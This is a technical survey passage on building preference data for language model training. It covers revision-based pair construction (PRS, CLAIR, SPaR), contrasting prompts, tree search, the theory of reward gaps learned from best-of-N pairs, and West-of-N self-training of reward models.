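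Random sampling stopped improving the trained model after one round, while PRS kept improving it for three. Sampling with a stated preference but no revision also kept improving the model, so revision wasn't necessary for continued improvement. Ye and Ng didn't test reasoning tasks, where they expect models to have more trouble improving their own answers.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3* that self-critique can improve answers to easy prompts but not hard ones. They prompted a 70-billion-parameter model to criticise and edit its own answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 57.6 to 64.6, but its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, fell slightly from 85.0 to 84.6. The average answer grew from about 2,200 to 3,587 characters because the model's critiques were long and often included requests for more detail.

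Wang and colleagues then trained one model to write critiques and another to make edits, using feedback and edits from more than 7,000 people. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 87.0. An editor trained to work without critiques scored 84.5, so specific criticism seems to help on hard prompts. Editing eight answers, with up to 16 useful critiques each, scored 91.0, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16 sampling with a similar number of tokens. In a small human test, judges rated the edited answers better on 16 prompts, worse on seven and about the same on 21.

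SFT on the edited answers also raised the original model's Arena-Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, even though the model then wrote only one answer per prompt. The score of a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of that gain probably came from imitating a stronger model.

### Principles and contrasting prompts

Anthropic's Constitutional AI used critique and revision in 2022, two years before PRS. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune on the rewritten answers. Ye and Ng note that this method aimed only at harmlessness and applied the principles after the first answer, whereas PRS puts the preference in the prompt from the start. PRS also uses a reward model to choose which draft to revise.

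In a later stage of Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reuses this step with 4,000 prompts. It samples the two answers at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 to make them more varied, and a judge picks between them using a randomly chosen principle.

A weak judge often can't tell two such answers apart. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both answers helped a user smear someone, yet the judge model gave one a 58% chance of being better. The method replaces the judge with two prompts, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one, and automatically labels the response to the first prompt as chosen. The prompts should make the responses differ in the desired trait but otherwise have nearly identical wording, so that the trained model doesn't learn irrelevant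 differences.

Yang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model and then a policy, and had people compare the results with those of the judge-based method on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the data, contrasting prompts won by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, which was also a stronger judge for the judge-based method, the scores were much closer, at 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness. Contrasting prompts therefore seem most useful when the available judge is weak. They make the labels more reliable, but unlike PRS, they don't involve a search for an especially good response.

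*RLCSD* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning. It places correct and incorrect solutions in otherwise identical prompts and measures how each changes the model's token probabilities. Subtracting one change from the other removes much of the effect of the solutions' shared style, so the remaining signal is more closely tied to correctness.

### Revising one thing at a time

Revision can also produce pairs that differ in only a few ways. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to write a story ending with "The devil is in the details." Two independent samples might retell Little Red Riding Hood and Hansel and Gretel, so they would differ in plot as well as in the ending. Revising only the ending keeps the plot the same. In a controlled test, training on pairs with different stories made the model worse at following the instruction than it was before training,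 while training on pairs with the same story made it better.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their method, CLAIR, the revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, and reported the largest improvement at any of 18 checkpoints. With a training loss that explicitly raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, CLAIR improved the score by 7.65 points, compared with 4.65 for pairs of the model's own samples. Using a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer instead of a revision as the chosen response lowered the score by 1.70 points, so the benefit didn't come simply from having a stronger model write the chosen responses.

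With DPO, however, training on CLAIR pairs raised the score by only 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for ordinary pairs. DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely, which is undesirable when the chosen response is much better than what the model usually writes. On a later version of the benchmark, the two datasets were nearly equal under DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20 points. Under the other loss, CLAIR led by only 0.6.

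*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) combines selection with revision. LFM2's developers sample five responses per conversation, add existing reference responses and have a panel of language models score them all. They pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and, for instruction-following data, revise the higher-scoring response using CLAIR. The final dataset has about 700,000 conversations.

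### Searching a tree of responses

A single attempt at revision often fails, so SPaR searches a tree of revisions. It starts from a response that breaks an instruction, generates several revisions and has a judge check each one. It then revises the ones that fail until a version passes. The passing version and the original response form a DPO pair. After three rounds, the average score of a Llama-3-8B model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 77.9 to 81.8. On the benchmark's strictest measure, removing the tree search lowered the score by 2.0 points, and removing revision altogether lowered it by 2.6.

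In SPaR, the same model judges and revises responses, and its judgements became more lenient than an outside judge's. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 73.5% of the model's revisions, and a fixed copy of the final SPaR judge accepted 71.0%. After three rounds of training, GPT-4o accepted 79.0% and the SPaR judge accepted 90.5%. The revisions improved, but much less than the model's own judgements suggest.

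In *Multi-Agent Sampling*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) search over both responses and models. At each step, their method picks an earlier response and a model to revise it. It favours choices that have earned high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. To compare this method with others, they used each to generate 160 responses per prompt and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best response. The table gives the model's scores after SFT and the computation used to generate data for each prompt.

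| Source of training responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Computation, 10¹⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 19.7 | – |
| Random, one model | 25.3 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| PRS, one model | 30.4 | 24.4 | 2.9 |
| Random, four models | 28.6 | 24.9 | 2.0 |
| Models revising in sequence | 34.0 | 21.9 | 3.3 |
| Tree search, four models | 34.0 | 27.5 | 3.0 |

PRS added 5.1 points over random sampling on AlpacaEval 2, but it used 45% more computation because the model had to read an earlier response before revising it. With the same computation, random sampling could draw about 232 responses instead of 160. If scores are normally distributed, the extra draws would raise the best response's average score by only about 0.12 standard deviations, so the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

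Tree search beat random sampling from the same four models, its fairest comparison, by 5.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Having the models revise one another's answers in sequence did as well as tree search on AlpacaEval 2 but much worse on Arena-Hard. Tree search can also favor responses that its reward model mistakenly scores too high. On translation, an outside scorer's ratings rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, for both tree search and PRS.

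A search can also branch within a response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes methods that generate several possible next segments, keep the highest-scoring ones and continue from there. Most reward models are trained to score complete responses, so they score unfinished ones less reliably. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead branches between the steps of a search agent. Because attempts share their opening steps, the same budget covers more attempts. With a budget of about two full attempts per question, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on branching attempts averaged 36.8 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 31.8 for independent attempts. With a budget of 16, the averages were 36.1 and 33.9.

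### Revision against independent draws since 2025

Later comparisons mostly measure final answers rather than training data, and they disagree. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that repeated self-refinement beat voting over independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, at equal token budgets. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In its sequential method, models were prompted to answer again or look for problems in their previous response, without being told whether it was correct.

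Reliable feedback may explain some of the difference. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small model retried AIME problems after a checker marked its first attempt wrong. Independent draws did slightly better when the budget allowed only a few attempts, but at large budgets, retrying matched the success rate of 2,048 independent draws with about 1.7 times fewer responses. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested ideas for training a small language model faster by running them. Searching from earlier results outperformed best-of-N after the first batch of 80 ideas. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, since the self-refinement in *The Sequential Edge* worked without a checker.

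Independent draws also seem to help newer models less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gain from dividing a budget among separate attempts declined with later model release dates on all five of its benchmarks. Developers can also combine the approaches. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) runs several independent teams of agents and keeps the best result.

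Which earlier responses the model sees also matters. Yu and colleagues tested a method that kept recent responses in the context regardless of quality. On a set of mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier levels and much better on the hardest two. Keeping only responses above a fixed reward threshold beat both methods at every level. It also beat keeping the three highest-scoring responses, because on a hard problem the top three may all be wrong, and the model then repeats their mistakes. PRS has the same weakness, since it revises the best draft however low its score.

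If all the responses are poor, the prompt may be the problem. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) samples two responses to each prompt and revises the prompt if either scores below a threshold. It then samples new responses and repeats the process until both pass or it reaches a limit.

A threshold is only useful if the scores are accurate. Yu and colleagues warn that when a reward model favours the wrong responses, putting those responses back into the context can amplify its errors. Their method still performed best with a reward model that scored complete solutions rather than individual steps, but its accuracy dipped slightly at the largest budgets.

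## What preferences do best-of-N pairs teach?

After scoring a batch of candidate responses, developers usually pair the best one with a worse one. This preference pair records which response won but not by how much. A reward model trained on such pairs still gives every response a numerical reward, and the gaps between rewards depend on how often each response appears as chosen or rejected. If developers build different pairs from the same scores, the rewards change.

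### Rewards come from frequencies

Suppose a developer independently draws the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response from another. Response a makes up 30% of the chosen draws and 10% of the rejected ones. Response b makes up 10% of the chosen draws and 20% of the rejected ones. Then a is chosen over b in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of pairs, and b is chosen over a in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. Among the pairs that contain both responses, a is chosen in 6/7, or about 86%.

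The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that 86% exactly if each response's reward is the logarithm of its chosen frequency divided by its rejected frequency. The reward of a is log 3, or 1.10, and the reward of b is log 0.5, or −0.69. The gap is 1.79, and σ(1.79) is 0.86. The same algebra works for any two responses, so the learned reward is

r(x, y) = log( P_chosen(y | x) / P_rejected(y | x) ) + c(x)

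where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved this for any pair of independent distributions. They also showed that the standard loss finds this reward, given enough data and a flexible enough model. True quality doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it influences which responses end up as chosen or rejected.

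DPO has a matching result. Its implicit reward is β log(π / π_ref), and setting that equal to the log-ratio and solving for the policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( P_chosen(y | x) / P_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived this formula, again for independent draws. They also show that the same policy minimises

KL(π ‖ P_chosen) − KL(π ‖ P_rejected) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

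so DPO moves the policy towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones, with a penalty for leaving the reference. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) had already proved a special case, in which the chosen responses come from an existing dataset and the current model writes the rejected ones. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training has nothing left to change.

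If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to P_chosen, and DPO has the same target as SFT on the chosen responses. But β is usually nearer 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. When the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the reference model, the ratio is about N × F^(N−1), where F is the response's quantile. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref × F^((N−1)/β), which is the best-of-M distribution with

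M = 1 + (N − 1)/β

With β at 0.1, training on best-of-4 data therefore targets a best-of-31 policy, which is about 2.5 nats from the reference, compared with 0.64 for a best-of-4 policy. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches this target, but the formula explains why a small β moves the policy much further on the same pairs.

### Ten responses, three values of N

Suppose a model has ten equally likely responses to a prompt, and a selector ranks them without error. The chosen response is the best of N draws, and the rejected response is a separate draw from the base distribution. The table shows the gaps in the learned reward.

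| Responses compared | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second best | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.65 |
| Best and fifth from the bottom | 0.75 | 2.23 | 10.91 |
| Second worst and worst | 1.10 | 2.71 | 11.09 |

The ten responses and their quality are the same in every column. Yet the reward trained at N = 2 implies that people would prefer the best response to the fifth-worst 68% of the time, and this figure rises to 90% at N = 4 and 99.998% at N = 16.

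The gaps are also uneven within each column. The learned gap between the worst and second-worst responses is larger than the gap between the best response and one five places below it, because the reward depends on the logarithm of F, and F doubles between the 10th and 20th percentiles, just as it does between the 50th and 100th. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the reward is stretched at both ends of the ranking, and the gap between the best response and the fifth from the bottom grows to 3.1, 8.7 and 39.5.

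The reward learned from best-of-N pairs preserves the selector's ranking of responses but not the sizes of the differences between them. In May 2026, Pukdee and colleagues applied their general result to best-of-N data and proved that a response the selector ranks higher always receives a higher learned reward, for any N and any base distribution.

The sizes of the reward gaps matter in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N selection. Best-of-N selection uses only the order in which the reward ranks responses, so all three rewards in the table would select the same ones. Reinforcement learning weighs reward against KL divergence, so a reward with wider gaps moves the policy further. Raising N from 4 to 16 in the training pairs has about the same effect as dividing β by five.

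Human labels can carry information about how strongly one response is preferred to another because people disagree. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) considers annotators who follow the Luce choice rule, under which the chance of picking a response is proportional to its worth. A reward model trained on their choices becomes a model of the annotators. If annotators pick one response over another 92% of the time, the reward gap between the two settles at about 2.4, however often the pair appears in the data. A reward model used as a selector picks the same response every time, so its pairs contain no such disagreement.

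Developers who have scores can also put the sizes back into the loss. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a widely used dataset of AI-scored responses, minimises

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

where m is the difference between the two annotated scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with a large difference then needs a wider reward gap to reach the same loss.

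### Why real pairs don't fit exactly

When the rejected response is drawn independently of the chosen one, it is sometimes the better of the two. For example, a fresh draw is better than the best of two a third of the time. These reversed pairs keep the learned gaps finite. In the ten-response example at N = 2, the fifth response from the bottom is chosen over the best one in 32% of the pairs that contain both, and a gap of 0.75 reproduces that rate.

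Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst pairs contain no reversals, because both responses come from the same batch and the one the selector ranks higher always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can match this 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite if one response always wins. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that in DPO the gap in implicit reward then tends to infinity whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference as it normally does.

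In practice, the gaps stop growing because training ends or the model can't widen them further. The learned reward therefore depends on the model and the training schedule as well as the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that best-vs-random and best-vs-worst data lead to the same loss, which rewards widening the gap in every pair. The two datasets differ only in how often each comparison occurs. A model that can't widen every gap will prioritize the most common comparisons.

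Real pairs come closer to the independent case as N grows, because reversals become rare among independent pairs too. For best-vs-random pairs, a reversal requires a fresh draw to beat the best of N, and the chance of that falls from 33% at N = 2 to 6% at N = 16. For best-vs-worst pairs, a reversal requires the worst response of one batch to beat the best response of another, which has a chance of one in 6 at N = 2, one in 70 at N = 4 and about one in 600 million at N = 16. The difference between the rewards learned from real and independent pairs provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-vs-random data and exponentially for best-vs-worst data.

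These guarantees are weak at realistic values of N. They assume that scores have a fixed maximum, and the constant in the best-vs-random bound grows roughly exponentially with that maximum. If scores range from −5 to 5, the bound at N = 1,000 is still larger than the greatest possible difference. The log-ratio formula is therefore a good guide to whether changes in N and the base distribution raise or lower the reward, but not to the exact gaps a reward model will learn from batches of four or eight. Pukdee and colleagues list small N among the open problems.

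Preferences can also fail to fit Bradley-Terry when people disagree, even if nobody's preferences are circular. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, this implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If the true figure is 95%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and Wills and colleagues show that a larger model can't remove the error.

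When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to common comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues tested this in their earlier paper by altering a set of artificial preferences so that they no longer fitted Bradley-Terry but had the same closest fit. With 131,072 pairs, the reward model came about as close to that fit as it did with the original preferences. But its predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the original preferences.

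They suggest treating dependence between the two responses as a warning sign, for example when the chosen response is an edit of the rejected one. Pairs built by revision, such as those in CLAIR and SPaR, have this dependence. Dependent pairs can still happen to fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the log-ratio formula no longer predicts what the reward model will learn.

### Wider gaps, fewer comparisons

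A reward model trained on limited data makes errors in its estimates, but it still ranks two responses correctly if the error in the estimated gap between them is smaller than the true gap. A larger N helps by widening the gaps, which grow in proportion to N − 1 when rejected responses come from the base distribution.

But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. In best-vs-random data, both responses fall in the bottom half of the distribution only if the whole batch does. That happens in 25% of batches at N = 2, 6% at N = 4 and one in 65,536 at N = 16. So 8,192 pairs with N = 2 include about 2,000 comparisons between two bottom-half responses, while 2,048 pairs with N = 16 probably include none.

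When the best response wins nearly every comparison, the data also contain little information about how the others rank, because the fourth-best and seventh-best responses both lose to it every time. Best-vs-worst data are narrower still. If a prompt has a fixed set of possible responses, a large enough N pairs the same best and worst responses again and again, and the middling ones never appear.

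Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. They take two reward functions that the model could represent and compute each function's reward gap between the two responses in a comparison. They then divide how much the two functions' gaps differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the test comparisons. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. If it is zero, two reward functions can agree on all the training data and still disagree on the test data.

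Putting the two effects together gives a lower bound on the share of test comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. For any k above zero,

share correct ≥ P( |log(F(a) / F(b))| ≥ k + M/N ) − D × C(n) / (N² k² λ)

Here a and b are the responses in a random test comparison, λ is the connectivity, n is the number of training pairs, and M and D are constants. The first term is the share of test comparisons with a wide enough gap. The second limits how often estimation errors reverse a ranking. Increasing N raises N² but tends to lower λ, and C(n) shrinks as n grows. Wider gaps are valuable when there are few pairs, because the estimation error is large. Once there are enough pairs to make the error small, a developer gains more by using the generation budget for additional pairs.

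The theory doesn't establish how quickly coverage falls. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on λ that shrinks exponentially with N, but their upper bound levels off, so λ might too. When they calculated connectivity directly, it fell as N grew, on both artificial data and real prompts.

Coverage also varies between existing datasets. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback prompts.

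| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest gaps but outperformed both safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that coverage matters separately from gap size. The evidence is thin because PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt.

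### Choosing N

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data with 16 possible responses, using independent rejected responses. Larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts from UltraFeedback and used a strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to select the pairs. On those pairs they trained a reward model consisting of a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. With best-vs-random pairs, 2,048 pairs from batches of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from batches of two. The first dataset required 32,768 responses and the second 16,384, so using batches of two took half as many responses but four times as many pairs.

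Small N overtook large N on the artificial data but never on the real prompts. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage matters less on the real prompts because the test comparisons aren't spread evenly over all possible responses. The linear layer may be another reason. It scores responses by features they share, so it can learn something about middling responses from comparisons that don't include them. Best-vs-worst pairs did better than best-vs-random pairs in small datasets and about the same in large ones. The broad pattern was the same when three other models generated the responses, though results for small datasets were noisier.

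Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. How much this helps with human labels depends on what counts as one label. They say that a knockout tournament can find the best of N candidates in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament needs N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for a batch of 16. Selecting the 2,048 winners that way would take 30,720 human comparisons, against 8,192 for the ordinary pairs that matched them. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of a batch at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

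### Candidates between the responses that matter

Developers can also change the base distribution, for example by sampling from a different model or filtering the candidates. Its effect on the reward is easiest to see for two particular responses. Let "below" be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the worse of the two, and "between" the share that scores higher than that but no higher than the better one. With rejected responses from the base distribution, the learned gap is about

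(N − 1) × log(1 + between / below)

Suppose a harmful answer sits at the 5th percentile and an acceptable one at the 15th. With N = 4, the gap is 3 × log 3, or 3.3. If the model wrote more mediocre answers, raising the share between the two from 10% to 20% while the share below the harmful answer stayed at 5%, the gap would be 3 × log 5, or 4.8. Increasing N widens every gap, whereas adding candidates between two particular answers in this way widens the gap between them.

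Pukdee and colleagues use this result to derive advice for three kinds of task. For safety, the base distribution should contain many flawed but harmless responses, which separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. For reasoning, it should contain many nearly correct solutions, since a model that writes mostly hopeless or mostly perfect solutions produces few in between. For general instructions, it should spread over the middle and upper range of quality.

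The experiments testing this advice used 512 best-vs-random pairs per dataset, with N = 4, and made responses in one 30-percentile-point band of scores more or less common. Based on the paper's sampling rule, boosting a band raised its share of candidates from 30% to about 68%, and thinning it lowered the share to about 8%.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, boosting the lowest band gave the clearest improvement, while boosting the highest band substantially lowered accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues take this as support for their principle, but the formula for the gap predicts the opposite. Boosting the lowest band increases the share of responses scoring below a harmful answer by at least as large a factor as the share scoring between that answer and a better one. It therefore can't widen any gap, and boosting the highest band can't narrow one. Coverage is a more likely explanation, because boosting low-scoring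 responses adds more comparisons of the kind used in the safety test to the training data.

On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, thinning the middle band raised accuracy and boosting the top band lowered it. The model was already strong, and its responses clustered around a reward score of 25. That was also the average for the chosen responses in the test, while the rejected ones averaged about 15. Pukdee and colleagues argue that pushing more responses to the top left too few in between. This is plausible, but a developer could predict it only by knowing where the test responses fall in the base distribution. On UltraFeedback, thinning the middle and upper range helped and boosting it hurt, though they describe the supporting evidence from the score distributions as weaker. The three tests show that the base distribution affects what a reward model learns even when N is fixed,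 but they don't yet give a reliable rule for choosing that distribution.

### When the selector is wrong

The proofs of all these results require only a consistent ranking, although the results assume a selector that always identifies the truly best response. They therefore also hold for a flawed selector that ranks consistently, if F is the quantile under its scores. The learned reward then preserves that selector's ranking.

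Suppose the selector in the ten-response example swaps the best response and the fifth from the bottom in its ranking, perhaps because the weaker one is longer. The learned reward then implies that people would prefer the truly better response 32% of the time at N = 2, but only 0.002% of the time at N = 16. The selector may have rated the two almost equally, but its pairs don't record that, and a larger N makes the wrong preference look more certain.

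The experiments couldn't reveal such errors. On UltraFeedback, the reward model that selected the training pairs also labelled the test set, so accuracy measured agreement with the selector. On GSM8K, the correct answers were known, but many correct solutions scored lower than incorrect ones for the same problem. Pukdee and colleagues therefore kept only test pairs where the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher, which removed the cases where the selector was wrong.

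If a judge picks the worse of two responses in a random 25% of comparisons, the learned gap still favors the better response, but the reversed pairs limit it to log 3, or about 1.10. If a selector makes the same mistake every time, there are no reversed pairs, so nothing in the data limits how far the gap grows in favor of the worse response.

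## Can a reward model improve by training on pairs it selected?

A developer with few human comparisons might use self-training, in which a reward model labels new pairs and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels contain only what the model already predicts, and He, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that a model trained on all of them performs the same as before. To improve the model, the developer has to keep only the labels most likely to be right, or add responses that the human comparisons didn't cover.

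### How West-of-N works

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, tried to do both. The name combines best-of-N and worst-of-N, and the method has four steps:

1. Train a base model on human comparisons.
2. Draw 64 responses from the policy for each new prompt.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst of the 64, and pair them.
4. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and these pairs.

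The base model takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. Comparing every pair in a batch of 64 would take 2,016 predictions, so Pace and colleagues ran a knockout tournament, which took 94. After 32 first-round comparisons, further rounds among the winners identified the best response, and further rounds among the losers identified the worst. The new model scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

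Extreme pairs are easier to label correctly than random ones. Suppose a model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does, and both are normally distributed. The model then orders two random responses correctly 75% of the time. If the pair is instead the highest- and lowest-scored of four responses, the order is correct about 89% of the time, and with 64 responses, more than 99% of the time. Accuracy rises because the average gap between the two scores grows from 1.1 standard deviations for a random pair to 4.7 for the extremes of 64, even though the errors are no smaller.

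### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues prove a version of this without assuming normal distributions. Let ε be the largest error in the base model's predicted preference, over all prompts and all pairs of responses. As N grows without limit,

probability that the label is correct ≥ 1 − 2ε

In the proof, with enough draws, no other possible pair has a higher predicted preference than the selected pair. The true preference for the selected pair is at most ε below its prediction, and the prediction for any other pair is at most ε below its true preference. The true preference for the selected pair is therefore at most 2ε below that for the pair on which people agree most. The last step assumes that people agree completely on that pair, which gives a guarantee of 90% when ε is 0.05. If they agree only 90% of the time, the guarantee falls to 80%.

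Complete agreement is a mild assumption with unlimited draws, because a language model will eventually write nonsense that nobody would choose, but a batch of 64 may contain no response that bad.

The limit on errors is harder to satisfy because it must hold for every pair, which can't be confirmed from a model's average accuracy. Suppose 2% of responses contain an invented quotation, and the base model always ranks these first while people always rank them last. Only 4% of random pairs include one, so the model could still order 96% of random pairs correctly. But 73% of batches of 64 contain at least one, and in each of those the model would choose a response that people rank last. Here ε is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

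Even when the labels are correct, the theorem doesn't show that the new model will improve, because the model may learn nothing from a correct label on an obvious pair.

### Results on Reddit summaries

Pace and colleagues tested the method with 11-billion-parameter T5 models on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the base model on half of the comparisons and took prompts for new pairs from the other half. In the table, accuracy is agreement with held-out human comparisons. The win rate is how often a separate judge model rated the reward model's top pick from 64 summaries higher than a single summary from the same policy.

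| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on clear comparisons | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary self-labelled pairs | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The win rates come from 1,000 prompts, so each has a standard error of about one point. Ordinary self-labelled pairs therefore made no detectable difference to the win rate, while West-of-N pairs raised it by 5.2 points.

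Best-vs-random pairs lowered accuracy but may have raised the win rate slightly. This is possible because the two measures use different responses. Accuracy is measured here on human comparisons that include many summaries the policy would rarely write, so it is an imperfect guide to how well a reward model ranks the policy's own summaries. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model is optimal for best-of-N selection if it ranks every response correctly.

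Pace and colleagues attribute the advantage of West-of-N to more reliable labels, but that may not be the whole reason. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, best-vs-random pairs from batches of 64 would have correct labels about 91% of the time, compared with 75% for random pairs, yet adding such pairs lowered accuracy.

Part of the accuracy gain probably came from the design of the base model. It compares two summaries directly and reached 72.5% accuracy, while the model in the first row of the table scores them separately and reached 70.9%. The West-of-N model therefore matched the base model that labelled its pairs but didn't surpass it. The gains were smaller when a model that scores single responses did the labelling.

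### Comparison with more human data

Pace and colleagues also trained reward models on all of the human comparisons. Across their datasets, adding West-of-N pairs helped at least as much as adding a similar number of human comparisons. They report that doubling the human data usually adds about 1 point of accuracy, compared with up to 2.3 points for West-of-N. When they trained summarisation policies with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 also preferred the policy trained with the West-of-N reward model to the one trained with all the human data.

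This doesn't show that the model's labels are as good as human ones, because the responses differed too. The West-of-N responses came from the policy, which assigned them probabilities orders of magnitude higher than it assigned the responses in the human dataset. To compare the labels alone, people would have to label the policy's responses as well.

### Filters, weak base models and a second round

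Pace and colleagues tried two filters on the West-of-N pairs. Keeping the pairs whose labels the base model was most confident about improved both accuracy and best-of-64 selection. Removing the pairs that the policy was least likely to generate improved accuracy less than the confidence filter did, but improved best-of-64 selection more.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering human comparisons by confidence made their reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the filter left too little data, and that close comparisons are still useful when people label them. If the base model labels a close pair, the label is more likely to be wrong.

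West-of-N improved all six base models in the comparison, but the weaker ones gained less. The improvement was relatively small on dialogues rated for helpfulness, where the labelling model's accuracy was only 66.9%. When the original labels came from an AI judge instead of humans, West-of-N performed about as well as a base model trained on human comparisons.

In a second round, Pace and colleagues trained the policy with reinforcement learning, sampled new summaries from it and used the latest reward model to select pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs gained less accuracy on the human comparisons but became better at picking the best of 64 summaries. Human comparisons of older responses can therefore understate how useful a reward model is to the current policy.

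Larger batches also make the base model more likely to pick a response it overrates. Pace and colleagues looked for signs of this overoptimization and found none up to N = 64. Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, kept rising with N. However, this test can't detect mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the base model.

### Filtering by score difference

West-of-N gets wide gaps by generating many responses, but developers who already have labelled pairs can discard those with narrow gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on human comparisons of dialogue and ranked the training pairs by the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps and used those models to train policies with reinforcement learning.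 The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' responses to the responses people had chosen in the dataset.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept by the gap filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

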